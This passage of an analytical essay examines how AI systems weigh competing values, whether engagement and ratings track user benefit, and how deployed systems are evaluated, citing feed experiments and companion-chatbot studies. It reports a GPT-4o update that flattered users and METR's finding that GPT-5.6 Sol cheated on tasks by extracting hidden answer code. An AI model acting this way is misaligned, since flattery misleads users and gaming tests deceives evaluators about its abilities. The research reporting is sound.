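In a 2020 version of their paper, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz describe a test of Amazon's facial recognition software, Rekognition, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU used the software to compare photographs of members of Congress with publicly available arrest photographs. Of the members it wrongly matched, 40% were people of colour, which the ACLU called disproportionate. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a high-risk task. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more correct ones, so whoever sets it decides how many correct matches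 to miss in order to avoid false ones.

These invented results show how to recover the hidden weight:

| Threshold | Correct matches | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 40 |
| Medium | 800 | 20 |
| High | 600 | 10 |

Let w be the number of correct matches worth giving up to avoid one false match. A police force that prefers medium to low gives up 100 correct matches to avoid 20 false ones, so w is at least 5. If it also prefers medium to high, it accepts 10 more false matches for 200 more correct ones, so w is at most 20. The force has acted as if w lies between 5 and 20, even if nobody there has discussed a weight.

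Stating the weight would help expose inconsistency. Suppose a second department gives up 50 correct matches for each false one it avoids. If false matches do equal harm in both places, the first department could tighten its threshold a little and the second could loosen its own. Together they could make more correct matches without more false ones.

This is a strong argument for publishing what a system trades away. Dobbe and colleagues accept part of it, since they say the ranking of values built into a system determines what it can do. According to Chang, even Aristotle, who denied that money could measure every value, hinted that a stipulated currency might do well enough for practical purposes. But a weight inferred from a decision only describes that decision. If the options were on a par, the person choosing may have settled the weight by choosing, in which case it cannot have been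 her reason for the choice.

### Limits and ranges of weights

Developers can also treat privacy as some people treat rights, and forbid certain trade-offs altogether. In a weighted sum, a leak of private data that subtracts 1,000 points becomes acceptable once the answer's helpfulness adds 1,001. A rule that first excludes answers with leaks and then compares the rest on helpfulness would reject the leak however helpful the answer was.

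Limits are harder to apply to risks. A rule against any chance of a leak would exclude every assistant that stores anything, so somebody has to choose an acceptable chance, such as one in a million, and that choice still trades the risk of leaks against usefulness. Once set, the limit does prevent a company from accepting more leaks whenever its product becomes more useful.

Another answer is to rank only the clear cases. Suppose people score each assistant out of 10 for privacy and helpfulness, and agree only that the weight on privacy should be between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest on helpfulness.

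| Assistant | Privacy | Helpfulness | Total if privacy weighs 0.4 | Total if privacy weighs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 8 | 4 | 5.60 | 6.40 |
| Faster private | 8 | 4.1 | 5.66 | 6.44 |
| Helpful | 4 | 8 | 6.40 | 5.60 |
| Leaky | 3 | 4 | 3.60 | 3.40 |

One assistant counts as better than another only if it scores higher under every permitted weight. Under this rule, the faster private assistant is better than the original private one, but neither is better or worse than the helpful one. All three are better than the leaky one. The rule reproduces the small-improvement judgements, which no single score could do.

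Using the same weight for both assistants in each comparison matters. The philosopher Joshua Gert proposed giving each option a range of values and ranking one above another only if its whole range is higher. The ranges for the two private assistants, 5.60 to 6.40 and 5.66 to 6.44, overlap, so his rule could not even rank the faster one above the original. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (2005), Chang argues that Gert's model breaks basic axioms of comparability and that perhaps no reasonable model of this kind can represent parity.

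Using a range of weights requires less agreement than using a single weight, but people still have to agree on the ends of the range. A range also leaves open the choice between the private and helpful assistants.

### Asking people, or not building the system

Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices and bring people in to make them. This would keep the most contestable decisions with people while letting software handle the clear ones. The proposal depends on the machine being able to distinguish the two. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents built to pursue several objectives at once are structurally unable to identify incommensurable options.

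Software of this kind can discard every option that another beats on every measure, which removes the leaky assistant from the table. But it would keep an assistant that scored 8.1 for privacy and 0 for helpfulness, which almost everyone would reject without hesitation. An option can therefore pass this test even when the choice is easy. A range of weights would identify this case if people had agreed on the range beforehand.

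Wang also thinks human involvement is insufficient in many settings. People cannot decide on each post in a feed that ranks posts for millions of users. They could instead decide the general policy, such as whether to use private messages to choose posts, and the feed could apply that decision until someone objects.

If people still disagree, Dobbe and colleagues want to preserve the option of not designing the system. Not designing it avoids imposing a contested trade-off on the people it would harm, but an owner with a failing memory might then go without the reminders that would let her live alone. Refusal is easier to defend when the harm would be severe or hard to reverse and people can meet the same need in another way.

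### Contextual multi-objective optimisation

Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, try to formalise several of these answers. They write an AI system's choice as

a*(c) ∈ G(A(c), L, C(c), S(c), U(c), Π).

Here c is the context and A(c) is the set of available actions. L records separate estimates for each action, such as its truthfulness and its risk to privacy. C(c) contains the constraints that apply, S(c) the people whose interests or preferences count, and U(c) what the system is uncertain about. Π is the procedure for resolving conflicts, and G combines all of this to select an action. A(c) includes asking a question, refusing, admitting uncertainty and passing the decision to a person, so the system does not have to answer.

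Zhou and colleagues accept a single score if testing shows that it is adequate. The score must rank actions much as human or institutional judges do, rarely select an action that breaks a constraint, and perform nearly as well under difficult conditions. A single score may meet this standard for software that passes or fails fixed tests, but often will not for open-ended advice.

They also prove that a weighted sum can fail whatever its weights. Suppose an owner asks her assistant to summarise her brother's medical letter. He has agreed to this in one case and not in the other. If the system scores only helpfulness and the sensitivity of the information, the two cases look identical:

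| Action | Helpfulness | Sensitivity | Right choice if he agreed | Right choice if he did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | 9 | 6 | Yes | No |
| Decline | 2 | 0 | No | Yes |

Any fixed weights put the same action first in both cases, so one of the decisions will be wrong. Adding consent to the scores solves the problem, for example by subtracting 1,000 points from a summary made without it. Zhou and colleagues accept this, and say their result does not rule out a single score in principle. The proof is an argument against leaving out relevant information. The small-improvement argument goes further. If its judgements are correct, no single score will fit them, even one that includes all the relevant information.

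Developers can use the framework to record limits, affected people and reasons to ask for help, but it does not specify what they should record. G can still be a plain weighted sum, so a company could adopt the notation without changing its objective.

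## Whether use and approval track benefit

A company can count how often people use its product and how many press the thumbs-up button, but it can't measure how much the product benefits them. People who accept market value as the measure of success see little problem with this, because users rarely keep returning to something useless. Critics who want better measures, or systems that treat their objective as uncertain, think use and approval can rise while benefit falls. Part of this dispute is factual, and experiments on feeds and chatbots bear on it.

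### A user with two sets of preferences

A well-meaning company can still go wrong if it infers what people want from what they do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, using a model of a feed whose operator cares only about making users happy, not about profit. They introduce the model with the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps without thinking, and a host who refills it. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

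The user in the model has an impulsive self and a considered self. After each post, there is a chance p that impulse carries her on to the next one, whatever she thinks of it. Otherwise her considered self decides whether to continue. There is also a chance q, after each post, that she still wants more. Until she has had enough, a post is worth v to her on average. After that, posts are worth nothing. Each post also costs her W, the value of what she could have been doing instead. Her expected benefit from a visit is

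(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

and the expected number of posts she views is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the posts she wanted and the second covers those she views on impulse after she has had enough. She decides deliberately whether to open the app, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative.

The company sees only the number of posts. In this table, with invented numbers, v is 2 and W is 1.

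| Feed | p | q | Posts viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As hard to put down as she will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Harder still | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these feeds produce visits of ten posts, but one gives the user twice the benefit she started with and the other gives her none. A company that kept strengthening its feed's pull would see visits grow longer until the user suddenly deleted the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only the strength of this pull, the feed with the longest visits always leaves the user with no benefit.

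Posts that appeal to impulse are often also more enjoyable. Suppose v rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1, with q still at 0.8. As visits get longer, the user's benefit then rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 at 6.2 posts, and falls to zero at 14.5 posts. A company running this feed would help its users by lengthening visits a little, but not by making them as long as possible.

Engagement and benefit can also diverge when impulse plays no part. A short video on how to mend a tap might take two posts' worth of attention and bring a benefit of 4 (v = 3, q = 0.5). A rambling series on the same repair might take five and bring 2.5 (v = 1.5, q = 0.8). Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best one, it either appeals more strongly to impulse or holds her interest for longer with less valuable posts.

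### When maximising engagement serves users

The same model shows when engagement is a safe target. Suppose the pull of impulse is never stronger than α in any feed the company could offer, and the average value of a post is always within β of some figure v₀. Then the user loses at most

2β × (posts viewed in the best feed) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

if the company maximises engagement instead of her benefit. With α and β both at 0.05, v₀ at 2 and five posts in the best feed, the loss is at most about 0.6, out of a benefit of roughly 5. If α is 0.5 instead, the limit rises to about 2.6. So engagement is a good target for products that people can easily put down and whose contents are all about equally worthwhile. A dictionary app probably qualifies, but a feed that mixes friends' news with scandal may not.

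To find out which kind of product it has, a company could ask people how satisfied they are after visits of different lengths, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the posts are probably valuable but hard to stop viewing. The company could also ask how much time people meant to spend and compare that with the time they spent. Allcott and colleagues' experiment on self-control problems in phone use started from the same gap between intended and actual use.

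The answer affects design as well as ranking. Suppose the company replaces one post in ten with a reminder to take a break. The reminders have no value in themselves, never trigger the impulse and never satisfy the user's interest. They raise her benefit from 1 to about 1.9 in the feed that is much harder to put down, but lower it from 5 to about 4.4 in the original feed, where she had no trouble stopping.

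Like Allcott and colleagues, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that what benefits a user is what she would choose on reflection. Their model also assumes that she correctly predicts how much a visit will benefit her, and it leaves out her friends. Under the model, a student caught in the TikTok trap would therefore count as benefiting from each visit.

### What Twitter's ranking chose

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a real feed satisfies users' considered preferences. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, which a chronological feed would have shown.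 They mixed the two sets and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

In Twitter's own randomised tests, people had spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. But the participants rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the chronological feed, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the algorithm's average tweet would rank at about the 52nd percentile of the chronological feed, and its average political tweet at about the 43rd percentile of that feed's political tweets.

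The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). Readers felt happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because a platform has a reason to leave people in a good mood.

These comparisons are stronger evidence than a link between angry posts and clicks, because each participant judged tweets from both feeds and the chronological feed reflected the accounts they had chosen to follow. But people who rate twenty tweets one at a time for a survey are not reading as they normally would. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the study covers a single moment, so it cannot show whether anyone's attitudes changed lastingly.

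Milli and colleagues tested a feed based on what people say they want, choosing each person's ten favourites from the roughly twenty tweets that person had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the reduction came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of non-hostile ones greatly reduced hostile posts without narrowing the feed in this way. That rule adds a judgement about what is good for society to what each user asked for.

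Other studies find a similar gap but provide less evidence about benefit. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people set how much their X feed should favour values such as caring or achievement. The resulting order was almost unrelated to that of the engagement feed, averaging 0.06 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The experiments, with 141 and 250 people, tested whether users could recognise the feed that matched their values, but not whether that feed benefited them. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 young adults who said they wanted high-quality news but often chose unreliable sources in a mock feed. The researchers had excluded people without such a gap, so the interviews help explain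 it but cannot show how common it is.

### Experiments that change the feed

Other researchers have changed what people see and measured the effects on them. Much of this work concerns affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. In a large set of studies during the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts for others, and showed others fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation.

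Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did find an effect on polarisation. Their browser extension used a language model to reorder X feeds as they loaded, so they did not need X's cooperation. For ten days, 1,256 volunteers saw either more or fewer posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. Seeing more of these posts immediately increased sadness and anger. Seeing fewer reduced polarisation, by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale according to later researchers. This experiment selected posts by what they said, whereas the Meta studies changed where posts came from or how they were ordered, which may explain the different results.

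The effect of a change can also depend on its direction. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users (4,965 of them, according to a Nature Asia press summary) to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their opinions became more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. People who moved the other way hardly changed their views.

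Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. It showed them more posts by conservative activists, and they followed some of those accounts and kept following them after the researchers switched it off. If they are right, an experiment that only switches an algorithm off, as some of the Meta studies did, can miss an effect that has already happened. The participants' party loyalties did not change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests this may be because political identity shifts more slowly than opinions on current issues.

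Whether the change of opinion was good or bad depends on one's politics. But a company that tracked only engagement would have recorded a success without knowing that it had also shifted its users' politics, which none of them had asked it to do.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest test of alternative rankings outside the companies' control ran from September 2024 to February 2025. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five algorithms, three chosen through a competition and two of the researchers' own. A browser extension applied the algorithms to Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time for up to six months. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept the platforms' normal ranking, and each of the others got one of the five alternatives.

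| Algorithm | What it did to the feed | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which, for example, liberals hold a typically conservative view | Not significant |
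| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 |

Across all five algorithms, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-run rise in the United States of about 0.6 points a year, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of that rise. For an individual, the change is very small, roughly a move from the 50th percentile of polarisation to the 49th. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party.

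Participants spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. The researchers say they do not know why the platforms differed. If time spent were a reliable sign of benefit, the same algorithms would have made people's time on X better and their time on Facebook worse, and nothing else in the results suggests that. The increase on X shows that a company can sometimes reduce polarisation without giving up engagement, since X's existing ranking was apparently not the one that kept people longest.

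Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of four questions. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that reading more news about the other side may simply be unpleasant, and that the team had not had time to refine the algorithms with users. Add News reduced polarisation but made people's experience worse, so a company that went by users' approval would have counted it as a failure. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarisation by about as much without a significant decline in experience, so reducing polarisation need not make users' experience worse.

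The algorithms had no detectable effect on well-being, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, even among people who had been given more news. The result on well-being does not support the claim that ranking algorithms make users unhappy or the claim that a better ranking would make them happier. But a change of under a minute a day on a desktop computer is a weak test of either claim.

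The polarisation result needs to be replicated. The researchers registered ten outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three. If a study tests ten unrelated outcomes and there are no real effects, at least one will pass the usual 5% threshold about 40% of the time unless the researchers correct for this. Polarisation was the only one of the three that did not also pass a stricter 1% threshold, which the results for experience and time on X did. Two findings support the polarisation result: the estimates for all five algorithms were in the same direction, and the effect was similar in size to that in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues.

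Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such an algorithm, partly because they could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. They also expect less polarised users to share less polarising posts, and think journalists and politicians might write differently if the ranking rewarded it. These predictions are reasonable, but no experiment on individual users can test the last two, because the rest of the platform stays the same.

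### How ratings helped to make a chatbot flatter people

Ratings can fail as a guide to benefit, although they seem better than time spent because a person has to stop and judge before giving one. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2025, showed how this can happen. OpenAI released it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later, after users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. Researchers call a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear sycophancy. OpenAI said that, besides flattering people, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

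OpenAI published its account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that May. The company said it had combined several changes that each looked helpful alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

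This can happen without any single signal being badly wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frank answer gets 8 from the main signal and 5 from users' ratings, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 8. If the ratings count half as much as the main signal, the frank answer scores higher, by 10.5 to 10. If they count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 14 to 13, and training pushes the model towards flattery on every question of this kind.

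The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before its release, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no evaluation that measured sycophancy, and it decided to go by the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The New York Times reported that users in the trial were also more likely to return to the new version each day. If that is right, ratings and return visits both favoured the version that OpenAI soon had to withdraw.

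The episode is good evidence that approval can mislead, but the evidence comes from OpenAI's own reconstruction of a single release. Several things changed at once in that release, so it does not show how much of the problem the ratings caused. Users' complaints were also feedback, and OpenAI acted on them within days. People can recognise flattery when it is crude enough, but a milder version might have gone unnoticed and stayed in the model.

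### Experiments on flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how flattery affects people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 people, who got advice about a quarrel from either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives.

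People who talked to the sycophantic model were more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Because the researchers assigned the models at random, the model must have caused these differences.

These experiments are the clearest evidence that approval and benefit can move in opposite directions, though that depends on what counts as a benefit. Someone who has put up with a bullying relative for years may be better off if she becomes surer of herself and does not apologise. The researchers also asked people about their intentions just after the conversation, and some may have made up with the other person a week later. The experiments do establish that a company could not learn from participants' ratings whether its advice had been fair to the other person in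 the quarrel, who never saw the conversation.

### Companion chatbots

Some people use chatbots mainly for company. In *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, an episode of Harvard University's podcast, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School says his research found that people feel less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot. The loneliest gained most, and people could get the same relief every day for a week, but they did not start the next day any less lonely. Greg Epstein, a chaplain at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), replies that this pattern suggests an addictive technology.

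Short-lived relief is not enough to decide between them. A meal also relieves hunger only until the next day, but that doesn't make food addictive. Epstein's worry would be justified if using chatbots for relief made people lonelier over time or led them to see less of their friends.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran what AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* called the largest study so far of chatbots and emotional well-being. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but reduced emotional dependence.

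Those comparisons are evidence of cause because the researchers assigned the conditions. The most widely reported finding is a correlation. At the end of the trial, people who had used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they saw less of other people. Participants chose how long to use it beyond the minimum, so loneliness may have led some of them to use it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier or less lonely overall.

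### What surveys of Character.AI users can show

On Character.AI, people talk to invented characters, including friends, partners and therapists. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used it. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, although 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". People who used it more intensively reported higher well-being, but those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, particularly if they also used it intensively or confided in it a lot.

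The amount of use and use for companionship therefore had opposite associations with well-being. A company that counted only hours could not have distinguished a user enjoying a role-playing game from one who had nobody else to talk to. But the survey cannot show that companionship use caused the lower well-being. People with fewer friends were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, and having few friends may itself make people unhappy.

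Public accounts of the study did not always keep this distinction. Stanford University (2026) quotes Diyi Yang, who led the research, as saying that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". PhillyVoice's headline, *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026), suggests a little more strongly that chatbots cause loneliness, which a single survey cannot establish.

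Following people over time rules out some of the alternative explanations. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and more of them then used it for companionship. Initial use had no direct association with well-being a year later, once the researchers controlled for initial well-being and current use. But people who kept up heavy use had slightly lower well-being.

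The researchers think this is because chatbots displace other people. In their results, someone whose use was one standard deviation more intensive at the follow-up spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and each standard deviation of time with others went with about 0.14 more well-being. Multiplying the two gives

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02,

so the path through human company accounts for a difference of about a fiftieth of a standard deviation.

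The researchers measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the data cannot show which changed first. Someone who moved to a new city might have lost touch with her friends, become unhappy and then turned to a chatbot. She would fit the pattern even if the chatbot had helped her. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return for the follow-up, and those who did may differ from the rest.

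Among those who answered the second survey, people whose use was one standard deviation more intensive at the start had almost twice the odds of still using chatbots a year later. Using them for companionship made no detectable difference to those odds. Whatever explains this, a company that judged success by retention would regard its most intensive users as its most satisfied, but by this evidence they were not doing better than the others.

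### What companies say they want for users

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they do not want to maximise the time people spend with their chatbots. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI said it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It added that it also watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful.

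The model of Kleinberg and colleagues gives this some support. In the model, impulse can lengthen a visit, but users decide whether to visit after deliberation, so return visits are better evidence of benefit than long sessions. But a return visit is evidence only that the user expects to gain something. In the earlier table, the person who views ten posts for no benefit and the person whose benefit is ten both open the app. Counting return visits would also have missed the harm from flattery in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, where participants were more willing to return to the flattering AI model, even though it had made them less willing to make peace.

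Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their reliance on it. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because she does them good and not out of compulsion. This standard describes the benefit itself, while OpenAI's return visits are a proxy for it. The standard is therefore closer to what matters but harder to check from usage logs.

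Usage also matters commercially to both companies. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the head of ChatGPT had told staff of a goal to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year, while a safer version of the chatbot was proving less popular. That goal is consistent with OpenAI's public statement, in which the company never claimed to ignore return visits. But a team with a deadline for raising daily users has a reason to prefer whichever version brings people back, and the April update had reportedly done that. Press reports of Anthropic's targets have mostly concerned revenue. Much of its income comes from businesses, many of which pay according to how much they use its models, so it also gains from greater use, though less from use by lonely people.

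### The evidence so far and an experiment that would add to it

Use is some evidence of benefit, since people do stop using products that do nothing for them, and most of the studies here found small differences rather than large harms. The best-supported conclusion is that when a company compares two versions of a feed or chatbot, the one that people use more or rate higher is not reliably the one that does more good. Choosing by use or ratings is most likely to mislead where impulse is strong, where flattery is possible or where the effects fall on someone else. The evidence that heavy use of companion chatbots makes people lonelier is still mostly correlational.

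Most experiments so far compare only a few versions, so they can show that use and benefit sometimes diverge, but not how often. A company could learn more by randomly giving new users one of perhaps twenty versions of a chatbot that differ in how agreeable they are and how likely they are to end a conversation or suggest calling a friend. It would pay another group to wait before starting. Three months later, independent researchers would compare the versions on return visits, ratings and outcomes that neither measures, such as time spent with friends or whether a quarrel had ended. They would also ask a friend or partner of each user about these outcomes, since that person is less likely to be swayed by the chatbot's flattery.

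With twenty versions, the researchers could plot each one's effect on use against its effect on people's lives. If the two effects rose together, the company could safely judge that product by its use. Otherwise, the plot would show which features had increased use without improving people's lives, or the reverse. New users are important because people who have already used a product may still be affected by the old version after it changes, as on X.

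Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two versions, researchers would need about 1,570 people for each version, or more than 31,000 across all twenty versions. To detect a difference of 0.03, about the size of the fall in polarisation in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, they would need about 17,400 for each. Measuring everyone beforehand would reduce these numbers. Few universities could recruit so many people, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit them in a day.

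## Evaluating deployed systems by their outcomes

Suppose a health service puts a chatbot on its website to tell patients how urgently they need care. Before launch, the developers can report a benchmark score, such as the share of medical exam questions the model answers correctly. After launch, they can report how many people use it. To find out whether the chatbot makes patients better off, the health service needs an outcome evaluation, which compares what happens to patients who have the chatbot with what would have happened to them without it.

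A benchmark is cheap to run, uses the same questions for every model, and can expose a bad model before it hurts anyone, but it usually tests the model alone on a fixed set of tasks. Usage figures come from real people with real problems, but they don't show what those people would otherwise have done. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash might have rung a nurse and got better advice. An outcome evaluation accounts for that alternative, but it is slower and more expensive, and its result applies to one version of a system in one setting. A sceptic can therefore accept that outcomes matter most and still doubt that anyone can measure them soon or precisely enough to guide a decision.

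### What benchmark scores measure

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" often are. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Some reused questions written for other purposes. A mathematics contest that bans calculators, for example, uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score on its questions would not predict how well a model calculates with larger numbers.

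Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 randomly chosen questions correctly and another answers 85 of a different 100. Two equally good models would differ by that much or more about a third of the time. With 1,000 questions each, they would differ by five percentage points or more about three times in a thousand.

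These percentages are rough. When a second reviewer read 46 of the papers, the two reviewers' agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also doesn't cover newer benchmarks such as GDPval, whose tasks come from professionals' own work. *Measuring what Matters* is still good evidence that a high score is often a poor measure of the ability named in a benchmark's title, since only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

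Statistics can help researchers check whether a benchmark measures the intended ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from the idea that benchmarks for mathematical reasoning should agree with each other, and that the pattern of agreement should distinguish one ability from another. This approach can identify a benchmark that measures the wrong ability, but it cannot show that the intended ability helps anyone.

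Evaluations of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, have a similar gap. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers on evaluating agents. Of these, 83% used technical measures such as accuracy or speed, 30% looked at human factors such as trust and usability, and 30% looked at economic effects. Only 5% tracked anything over time. Companies may run better evaluations in private, which the review could not include. But when a company claims that agents have raised productivity and publishes only technical scores, outsiders cannot check the claim.

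### How cheating changed a test result

Even a carefully designed test can give very different results depending on how the testers score it. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that this measure is not how long the model can keep running.

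GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
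| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given, as the estimate is beyond the test's reliable range |

The results differ so much partly because the test contains few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Suppose that on ten long tasks a model solves two honestly, cheats on six and fails two. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 50% if the testers leave those tasks out. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to half, so the scoring of a few long tasks can change it substantially.

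How to score cheating depends on what someone wants to know. A company that needs working software should count it as failure, because a program that passes by copying the answer may not work anywhere else. A researcher worried about the most a model could do has less reason to, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task legitimately. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating makes the estimate of the model's ability too high if the model mostly cheats on tasks it can't solve, because the remaining tasks are too easy.

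METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. By publishing all three figures rather than one, METR let readers see how much the answer depended on the scoring rule.

### From code to software that people use

An AI tool can greatly increase one kind of output without much effect on what reaches the public. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

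Developers who had adopted everything from autocomplete to agents that work unattended made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to a program), worked on 50% more projects, and published 30% more releases (finished versions).

The researchers think the later stages hold developers back, because people still have to review code and decide what to publish. They estimate how easily extra code can replace human effort at each stage with a figure called the elasticity of substitution, which comes out at 0.25. In a simple version of their model with one stage and equal weights, output is

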